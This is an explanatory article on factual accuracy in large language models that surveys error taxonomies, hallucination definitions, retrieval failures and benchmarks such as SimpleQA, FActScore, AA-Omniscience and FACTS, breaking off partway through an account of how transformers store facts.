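# Factuality in Large Language Models: Stored Knowledge, Retrieval and Reliability in Specialised Fields

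## What counts as a factual error and where it arises

In research on large language models, factuality means that a model's statements agree with established facts about the world. A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look things up, but the models sometimes produce falsehoods as fluently as truths. ChatGPT, for example, falsely described an Australian mayor as having been convicted of bribery and imprisoned. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gathered the early research on such errors and sorted it by cause. Its categories are a good starting point, though work from 2025 and 2026 gives reason to revise some of them.

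### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the next token of its training text as well as it can. When someone asks a question $q$, the model computes from those weights a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. An answer $a$ of $n$ tokens therefore has the probability

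$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. No step looks anything up. If the training text repeated often enough that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" gets a high probability after the matching question, and researchers call facts held in this way parametric knowledge. For a person whom the training text barely mentioned, the probability may spread over many plausible names. The decoding rule still picks one, unless training has also made "I don't know" a likely reply.

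A system can also add documents to the model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In the usual pipeline, as Wang and colleagues describe it, software loads the documents, cuts them into passages, converts each passage into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the embeddings in an index. When a question arrives, the system searches the index for the passages closest in meaning and puts their text into the prompt. A web search engine can fetch the text instead. Each factor in the formula becomes $p_\theta(a_t \mid q, D, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$, so the prediction also depends on the documents $D$. Retrieval does not change the weights, so even with the right passage in the prompt, the model can still answer from what it learned in training, or mix the two.

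### Factuality, hallucination and grounding

Wang and colleagues define factual information as common sense, world knowledge and specialised domain facts that a dictionary, Wikipedia or a textbook can confirm. They set aside disputed facts. An answer can be true or false for largely unrelated reasons, and two further terms help to distinguish them.

*HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference between factual error and hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ended in September 2023, and in December 2024 the model names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so it is a factual error and not a hallucination.

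A hallucination is a plausible statement with no basis in the model's knowledge or its sources. For example, a model asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, describes the shop's unusual collection of novels.

A statement is grounded if a given or cited document supports it, whether or not the document is right. If a model is given a text that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked where the Games took place according to that text, the answer "Paris" is true but ungrounded. Bang and colleagues classify that answer as an "intrinsic" hallucination, which conflicts with the input, and the bookshop example as an "extrinsic" hallucination, which conflicts with the training data.

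Wang and colleagues use a table to classify example responses by whether they are factual and whether they are hallucinated. Their "hallucinated but factual" examples include a story about a rabbit and a dog when the user had asked for a rabbit and a wolf, and the reply "Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower" to a question about the capital of France. Their "non-factual but non-hallucinated" examples include "I don't know", a vague remark about the causes of the Second World War, and the bare answer "Neil Armstrong" to a question about who landed on the Moon with Apollo 11.

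The table correctly shows that an unhelpful answer need not be a hallucination, and that an answer can depart from its source and still be true. But some of its classifications are hard to defend. It counts a true aside about the Eiffel Tower as a hallucination, and by that standard the word would cover anything nobody asked for. It also counts "I don't know" as non-factual, which is right only in the sense that the answer gives no fact. Since the answer says nothing false, it is better to count it as an abstention, separate from both right and wrong answers.

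### Causes in the model, the documents and the generation of text

Wang and colleagues place the causes of factual error at the model, retrieval and inference levels. At the model level, the most obvious cause is missing domain knowledge. BloombergGPT, a model for finance, correctly named Philippe Donnet as chief executive of the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, while the general-purpose GPT-NeoX named three other people. A model's information can also be out of date. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2021, replied that Russia had not attacked Kyiv. A model can also fail to memorise its training text. ChatGPT missed questions that researchers had built from Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia was part of that text. Further training on new data can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Finally, a model can fail to reason from facts it has. A model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer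 as Tom Cruise's mother may reply, when asked who Pfeiffer's son is, that this information is not widely known.

"Failure to memorise" is the weakest of these categories because it combines facts that were never stored in the weights with facts that are stored but that the model fails to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and find that recall failures are common even in frontier models. They would also count the Pfeiffer case as a failure of recall rather than of reasoning.

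At the retrieval level, errors can arise because the documents contain too little information or distracting detail, because the model misreads them, or because they are false or contradict each other. In the survey's example of a contradiction, a model had two articles. One reported that a James Vincent had died in Long Beach in August 2023, and the other reported that a jury had convicted a James Vincent of murder over the shooting of Luka Grabb in 2018. Asked when Vincent died, the model gave the Long Beach date. Wang and colleagues suggest that it should have added that, according to the second article, Vincent was murdered in 2018. But that article identifies Vincent as the killer, not the victim. The two articles may also be about different men.

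The inference level covers errors that arise while the model is generating text. In snowballing, an early mistake leads the model to make further ones. For example, a model answered "yes" when asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, then named John P. Hale, who had studied elsewhere. Decoding causes errors when the rule for picking tokens selects a continuation that misrepresents the knowledge stored in the weights. Wang and colleagues list exposure bias as the third inference-level cause, although they define it as a skew in the training data that leads the model to produce common phrasings instead of correct ones. Many researchers use the term for the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own output. In the survey's example, a model writes "he" for a character called Aamari where the expected pronoun was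 "xe". The prompt as printed never states Aamari's pronoun, so it is doubtful whether "he" is a factual error.

### Two examples worked through

An error can be hard to attribute to a single cause. One question in the survey asks for the nationality of the director of the 2006 film *Citizen Mavzik*. The system retrieved a short biography of Alan Melikdjanian, which identifies him as the director of this Russian-language film about a Russian immigrant family. The model then inferred that the director is Melikdjanian, that he is from Russia, and that the answer is therefore Russia.

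The passage supports the first step but has no evidence for the second, since "Russian" describes only the language of the film and the family in its story. Melikdjanian is an American filmmaker from Riga, which was then in the Soviet Union. Wang and colleagues reasonably class the error as distraction, but the irrelevant sentences could mislead the model only because the passage did not give Melikdjanian's nationality. Removing those sentences would have left the model with no nationality to report, while a second search, for Melikdjanian instead of the film, would have found one.

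The other question was who married Gerard I, a count of Guelders, a medieval territory in the Low Countries. The system retrieved the Wikipedia article on Gerard III, who married Margaretha of Brabant in 1206, and the model named Margaretha as the wife of Gerard I, who had died in 1129. Wang and colleagues blame the model for misunderstanding an accurate document, but the document was about the wrong man, so the search had failed before the model misread the result. An automatic check that only looked for Margaretha's name in the passage would have accepted the answer.

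Even the right article would not have given a clean answer, because historians do not know whom Gerard I married. The case for one candidate, Clementia of Aquitaine, seems to depend on a forged document. The other candidate is a daughter of Count William I of Burgundy whose name is unknown. A good reply would explain this. The question is awkward for a survey that limits itself to undisputed facts. Some apparent failures of reading, like this one, are also failures to abstain.

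### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Wang and colleagues use "retrieval" to mean fetching documents. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing hallucinations, uses "memory retrieval" to mean that a model recalls a fact from its own weights. "Memory" is also ambiguous. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), memories are notes stored outside the model. A "retrieval failure" there means that the system did not fetch the relevant note, and a "utilization failure" means that it fetched the note but misused it.

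From here on, a model recalls facts from its weights and a system retrieves documents. Notes in an external store count as documents. The other recurring terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge | Facts that a model's weights hold after training, usable without looking anything up |
| Knowledge gap | A fact that the weights do not hold, because it was absent, rare or too recent in training |
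| Long-tail fact | A fact that few documents mention |
| Recall failure | A fact that the weights hold but the model does not produce when asked |
| Document retrieval | Fetching outside text, by search engine or index, for the model to read before it answers |
| Retrieval failure | An error in finding or using outside documents, never a failure of the model's own memory |
| Knowledge conflict | Disagreement between stored knowledge and a document, or between documents |
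| Thinking | Intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer |
| Abstention | Declining to answer, or saying that one does not know |
| Calibration | The match between a model's confidence and how often it is right |
| Atomic claim | A short statement of one piece of information, which a checker can judge on its own |

### Later schemes

Wu and colleagues built PRISM because a wrong answer on an ordinary benchmark does not show which part of the process failed. It has 9,448 items in four categories. Knowledge errors come from wrong or outdated information in the model's weights, while missing knowledge means the weights lack the information. In a reasoning error, the model has the facts but combines them badly. In an instruction error, it has the knowledge and reasoning ability but violates an explicit user constraint. Each item is designed to test only one of these categories.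 For example, the missing-knowledge items draw on news from March to November 2025, invented entities and private information, while the reasoning items supply all the premises in the prompt.

Separating wrong from missing knowledge improves on the survey, because a stored error needs correcting, while a gap needs filling or an admission of ignorance. However, recall failure has no category of its own. Wu and colleagues define missing knowledge as absence from the weights, but acknowledge in their discussion that the same kind of failure can occur when the model has the knowledge but does not recall it. Their "hallucination rate" is also very broad. It is 100 minus the score on each task, so it rises even when a reply uses a comma after the user has forbidden commas.

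Among 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate, at 13.9%. These averages combine very different rates for different types of error. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of any model on missing knowledge, at 5.6%, but its rate on reasoning was 24.7%. Models that ranked well on knowledge errors also tended to rank well on reasoning (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation with following instructions was much weaker (0.26).

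Training that reduces one kind of error can also increase others. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on worked mathematical reasoning, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95% to 89%. However, its knowledge errors rose from 43% to 67%, missing knowledge from 12% to 30%, and instruction errors from 35% to 62%. Each of these increases was much larger than the six-point improvement in mathematics, but results from one model and one training set cannot show how large a trade-off to expect elsewhere.

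Other researchers use "hallucination" much more narrowly. Bang and colleagues, and later Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) in *HalluHard*, reserve it for statements that neither the model's training nor its input supports, which excludes outdated facts learned in training. The argument for separating fabrication from gaps in knowledge is that they need different fixes. Abstaining prevents fabrication but doesn't add the missing knowledge, which documents can supply, so a developer could not tell from a single score for both problems what to fix. Outsiders can rarely check a statement against all of a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues draw test questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models trained on it.

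By contrast, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count any false claim as a hallucination, provided that the evaluator states the reference used to judge it. An evaluation must specify a reference world $W$, the part of it available to the model, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. A truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ then labels each atomic claim $c$, made in response to an input $x$, as true, false or unknown. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is labelled false. Suppose that a prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the prompt, but correct if it is the real world.

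Each definition counts some answers that the other excludes. If answers are checked against the real world, the outdated answer about Tokyo is a hallucination for Liu and colleagues but not for Bang and colleagues. If a model makes up a population of two million for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, Liu and colleagues label the claim "unknown", so by itself it would not count as a hallucination under their definition. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the definition used to measure it. The narrow sense is more useful for tracing causes, and figures from benchmarks that use another sense need a note saying so.

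### Matching remedies to failures

Researchers can test a diagnosis by applying the remedy and checking whether the error goes away. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, researchers gave two models the correct knowledge for questions in a sample of earlier failures. This fixed 91.0% of the errors that a classifier had labelled as incorrect recall in one model and 84.7% in the other. Where a model had stated a rule correctly but misjudged its scope, it fixed 75.9% and 78.9%. Recall errors were fixed more often, as expected, but the difference was modest, and the supplied knowledge evidently also fixed many errors that had looked like bad reasoning. The test also cannot distinguish a recall failure from a knowledge gap, since supplying the fact fixes both.

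A model can seem to have forgotten a fact that it still stores. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of the cases, the problem was the format or wordiness of the reply. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90.0% of the answers, so most of these facts were still stored in the weights.

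*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) examines answers drawn from documents by comparing the passages a model cites with those that contain the answer. The model may cite none of the right passages, or it may miss some or include irrelevant ones. It may also cite the right passages but fail to combine them, or cite passages that support the correct answer but write down the wrong name or value. Better search would help with the first of these problems but not the last. The table below applies the same reasoning to the other causes of error.

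| Failure | What goes wrong | Remedy it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The weights lack the fact | More or better training data, or document retrieval; otherwise abstention |
| Wrong or outdated stored fact | The weights hold a false or old version | Further training or direct editing of the weights; a current document |
| Recall failure | The weights hold the fact but the model does not produce it | Different prompts, thinking, training that improves access to stored facts |
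| Apparent forgetting | Answers get worse after fine-tuning | Worked examples in the prompt; retraining only if the fact is really gone |
| Reasoning failure | The model combines known facts badly | Thinking, smaller steps, reasoning training with checks for losses elsewhere |
| Guessing | The model answers without adequate knowledge | Better calibration, and training that rewards abstention |
| Insufficient documents | The search misses the evidence | New queries, further searches; otherwise abstention |
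| Distracting documents | Irrelevant detail shapes the answer | Filtering and ranking of passages; training to ignore irrelevant text |
| Misread documents | The model mistakes what a passage supports | Checks of names, dates and claims against the passage |
| False or conflicting documents | A source is wrong, or sources disagree | Weighing of sources; an answer that reports the disagreement |
| Snowballing | An early error leads to later ones | Separate verification of atomic claims, then revision |
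| Decoding error | Token selection misrepresents stored knowledge | Less random selection of tokens |
| Skewed training data | A common pattern displaces the correct answer | More balanced training data |
| Instruction error | The answer breaks a constraint set by the user | Instruction training; no factual remedy unless the answer is also false |

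## How factual accuracy is measured

Researchers measure factual accuracy in two main ways. They ask a model short questions that each have one known answer, or they have it write a longer text and check the claims in it. In both cases, they usually use another language model to do the grading. They also have to decide what counts as an error and how to score a model that declines to answer. These decisions can change how models rank even when their answers stay the same.

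### Short questions with one answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which soon became a standard test of parametric knowledge. Models answer its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, without documents or search. Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a supporting web page. They also read four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator then answered it independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched.

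The questions are therefore hard by design, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of the questions people normally ask wrong. Some of the reference answers are also faulty. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8% turned out to have real problems, so Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

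ChatGPT marked each reply as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Its prompt contained the question, the reference answer, the reply and some marked examples. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reply "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because part of it contradicts the reference answer, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 marked replies and disagreed with the grader on two. The grader's task is easy because it only has to compare two short texts and doesn't need to know the answer itself.

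With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ not attempted, SimpleQA's headline number is an F-score. This is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right:

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

Wei and colleagues point out that a model can exploit the F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The threshold is actually lower than that. An extra answer adds 2 to the denominator and an extra abstention adds 1, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds $c/(2c+2i+n+1)$, or roughly half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% would gain from guesses it was only a little over 20% sure of. Deducting points for wrong answers closes this loophole, and the size of the deduction determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

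In 2024 the best model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 42.7% of the SimpleQA questions right. Scores from that time are now out of date, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the question set in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that 119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that almost a third of all answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, and questions whose source websites restrict the use of their content by AI developers. They also balanced the topics and corrected or dropped disputed answers, which left 1,000 questions.

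The marking also changed. The original prompt required numbers to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, so a model that put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new reference answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. On the same 1,073 questions, adding such ranges raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. A two-point difference between models marked under different rules may therefore be due to the marking alone.

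Haas and colleagues also kept the set hard by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This probably puts those models, and perhaps closely related ones, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored significantly lower on the new set than on the old one.

The F-score depends heavily on the share of questions a model attempts. In the same results, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, at 54.1% and 53.8%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, so their F-scores were 28.3 and 52.3.

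By December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Models with search tools get almost every question right. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% for GPT-5 with web search on the original SimpleQA, close to the highest possible score if about 3% of the questions are faulty. Scores on these tests are a useful measure of parametric knowledge but a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that can look things up.

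### Checking long text claim by claim

A biography or a report has no single reference answer, and even one sentence can mix truth and error. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote about people's lives. They therefore split each text into atomic claims and counted how many a chosen source supports. For a response $y$ with a set of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

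$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. If Wikipedia supports 21 of the 30 claims in a biography, the biography scores 70%. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts that it answers.

Min and colleagues first did this by hand, using biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a model's draft list of claims, set aside the irrelevant ones and checked the rest against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%, although PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

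A claim labelled "not supported" is not always false. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found 13 that were each contradicted by a single sentence in Wikipedia. The relevant pages did not mention another seven, five were subjective, and the annotators had made a mistake on three.

In the automatic version, one model splits the text into claims, a retrieval system finds Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model judges whether the claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. That accuracy applies to the average, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a small model based on LLaMA, but most of its errors were unsupported claims it accepted, so its overall score could be further from the human one.

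FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less, and prompts it declines do not count. Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, two open models from 2023, had very similar scores, but Vicuna made about 51 claims per biography and Alpaca about 17. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside the score.

Relying on one Wikipedia page also causes errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because it is not in the article on Flaherty, although the article on the film confirms it. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims, free to search the whole internet, and FActScore agreed with the majority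 on only 70% of them. This is compatible with the two-point error that Min and colleagues report, because their annotators used only Wikipedia and they compared average scores rather than individual claims.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaces Wikipedia with Google. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the response into atomic claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the title.
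3. It discards claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. For each remaining claim it writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, normally five times.
5. It decides whether the collected results support the claim.

SAFE agreed with Zhao and colleagues' annotators on 84% of claims, but took 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per response when its steps ran one after another.

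SAFE's main weakness is in the fourth step, where it sees only search snippets, the few lines that Google shows under each link, and never opens the pages. As Fan and colleagues explain, this can cause errors in both directions. SAFE may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that no snippet includes, or accept a false one because a snippet read out of context seems to confirm it. The problem is worst for technical claims that depend on an exact definition or figure.

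Fan and colleagues compared SAFE with human annotators on more than 120 claims from answers to research questions. SAFE agreed with the annotators 81.8% of the time on whether a source supported the content of a claim. A judge that reads full documents agreed with them 87.9% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The claims came from only ten responses, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

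Zhao and colleagues found that the fact-checker SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that surplus results could distract the model. Their own checker first checks claims against a Wikipedia page, then runs a single Google search for any the page does not support. It reached 89% agreement at about a seventh of the cost.

*ElementCheck* (2026) summarises three further refinements, *VeriScore*, *VeriFastScore* and *FaStFact*. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, leaving out opinions and advice. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact reads longer sections of documents because snippets are often insufficient, and skips the search when the checking model is already confident about a claim.

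### AA-Omniscience and the cost of a wrong answer

Claim-by-claim scores leave out the prompts that a model declines, and SimpleQA's F-score rewards guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed *AA-Omniscience* around the choice between answering and abstaining. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

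A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unclear ones. For instance, one question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. It had many possible answers until the program specified a 2020 Privy Council case. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording could suit OpenAI's models, and that the questions are all in English and lean towards sources from English-speaking countries.

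Models get no documents or tools. They are instructed to give only the answer and to say so clearly if they do not know it, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then assigns one of four grades. If the reference value is 24.8, for example, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested precision, and "28.0" is incorrect. A statement of uncertainty counts as an abstention.

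Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers. The three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

"Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, which is broader than the definition in HalluLens. The rate also has an unusual denominator. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers.

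The table applies the formulas to three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 40% | 20% | 28 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 93 | 2% | 5% | −3 |

Model A gives ten more right answers than model B, but when it lacks the right answer, it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. It gave wrong answers to 45 of the 50 questions it failed to get right, a rate of $45/50 = 90\%$. Model B gives 33 fewer wrong answers and has a much higher index, although ranking by accuracy would put A first.

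Model C is a tiny model that refuses nearly everything. It has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, at $5/98$, although more than two thirds of the answers it does give are wrong. The index is harder to game, but a model that refused every question would still score 0, which would have been high enough for fourth place among 36 models at the launch in November 2025.

Only three models scored above zero on the index at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. The ranking also varied by field.

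Current results are far higher. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the index formula is unchanged, about 12% of its answers are wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, meaning that of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, it answers slightly more than half wrongly and abstains or answers partially on the rest.

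Settings of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. Without its accuracy, we cannot tell whether LFM3-1.7B has a reasonable amount of knowledge and avoids guessing beyond it, or resembles model C.

The best index rose from 4.8 to 67, but the test changed over that period, so scores are best compared within one version. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. This change alone would make progress look smaller than it was. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded the grading models for its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and scores rose slightly. If the upgrade covered AA-Omniscience, it would have made progress look larger than it was.

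Leaked questions probably explain little of the rise. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones. Models that had memorised the public questions would have scored higher on them.

### The FACTS suite

AA-Omniscience tests only what a model can answer without help. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests of different abilities. Google built the suite and runs it with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions.

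- **Parametric** has 2,104 trivia questions that Wikipedia can answer but that open models found difficult, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions that often need several web searches in a row. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. All models use the same search tool.
- **Grounding** tests whether a long answer stays within a document supplied in the prompt.
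- **Multimodal** has 1,522 questions about images.

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four accuracies. These are some of the results from December 2025, in per cent:

| Model | FACTS score | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
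| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The average score doesn't show how much a model's performance varies between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was much better than its predecessor at recalling facts and searching, but worse at keeping its answers to what a document says. GPT-5 mini had about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's parametric score but still beat it at search. For someone choosing a model to summarise contracts, the grounding score is more useful than the average.

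The low multimodal scores partly reflect strict marking. To pass, a response must include the essential facts from a human-written list and contradict nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it misdescribed the artist's signature. The automatic judge is also less reliable here than on short answers. Its agreement with human judgements, measured by F1 score (maximum 100), was 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions.

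No model reached 70% overall in December 2025. The December table is now a year old and predates Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models, so it doesn't show how current models compare. Kaggle hosts a live leaderboard.

### Letting the model choose the subjects

In all the tests described so far, researchers chose the questions or subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) instead took all but the first subject from links in the models' own articles. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article about the engineer Vannevar Bush from parametric knowledge alone, then articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on until there were about a million articles. Two open models wrote about 120,000 articles each from the same starting point.

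A judging model extracted up to ten atomic claims from each article and compared them with evidence. The system searched for this evidence using only the subject's name, so the article could not influence the results. The model labelled each claim as supported, refuted or undecidable from the evidence. FActScore would have grouped refuted and undecidable claims together.

Saeed and Razniewski took a random sample of 1,000 articles written by GPT-5-mini. Wikipedia covered the subjects of 567 of them. It supported 68.4% of the claims in those 567 articles, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. Selected websites had usable evidence on 779 of the subjects. They supported 56.5% of the claims and were inconclusive on 42.8%.

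Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with the scores above 90% that leading models reach on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The two figures, more than 21 points apart, measure different things. Every MMLU question has a known answer, whereas nearly a third of the encyclopedia's claims had no verdict. The real accuracy of the articles could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, depending on how many of those claims are true.

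A low refutation rate is weak evidence that the undecidable claims are true. If a model invents a minor prize for a little-known chemist, no source is likely to deny that the chemist won it. Saeed and Razniewski still sometimes treat these claims as obscure but genuine knowledge. They argue that the model does not assert more falsehoods as its subjects become more obscure, because the share of refuted claims stays at 2% or less. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper that presents the encyclopedia's website, they are more careful and accept that the evidence cannot separate rare knowledge from plausible hallucination.

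One article shows how much measured accuracy depends on the source used to check claims. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six undecided. The selected websites confirmed five of those six. But a large academic conference is well documented online, so the same success is unlikely for most obscure subjects.

The judge also makes mistakes, though these seem too small to explain the result. In a sample of 99 verdicts, 33 for each label, a human annotator counted 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 undecidable claims, so the judge had used the refuted label too often.

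Fixed question sets can exclude undecidable claims, which no source settles. SimpleQA does so because it admits a question only if two people find the same answer and can cite sources for it. Such claims are common in what models write, and more so for less famous subjects. Wikipedia supported 94.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects one link away from Vannevar Bush, but only 56.0% at six links. The models also chose very different subjects. Only 7.3% of the subjects in the three encyclopedias, compared at equal size, appeared in all of them, so any single list of questions would miss most of what at least one model writes about.

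## Facts missing from the model and how to add them

When a model writes about an obscure subject, its weights may not contain the relevant facts. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models hold most encyclopedic facts. The remaining gaps are therefore mostly facts that few documents mention, that changed after training, or that later training damaged. Developers can try to fill these gaps with better training data, further training or direct edits to the weights. How well each method works depends on how a model stores a fact.

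### How training stores a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

A model learns that Paris is the capital of France through many small changes to its weights, not by storing "Paris" at an address. Whenever the model gives the next word of its training text a low probability, the training algorithm slightly adjusts many weights to raise that probability. After enough sentences about the French capital, the vector for "France" sets off a computation that makes "Paris" likely.

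Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an influential account of this computation. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward network turns a token's vector $x$ into

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where the weights form a list of keys $k_i$ and a list of values $v_i$. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches a key. The function $f$ typically replaces negative matches with zero, and the network adds up the values in proportion to the matches that remain.

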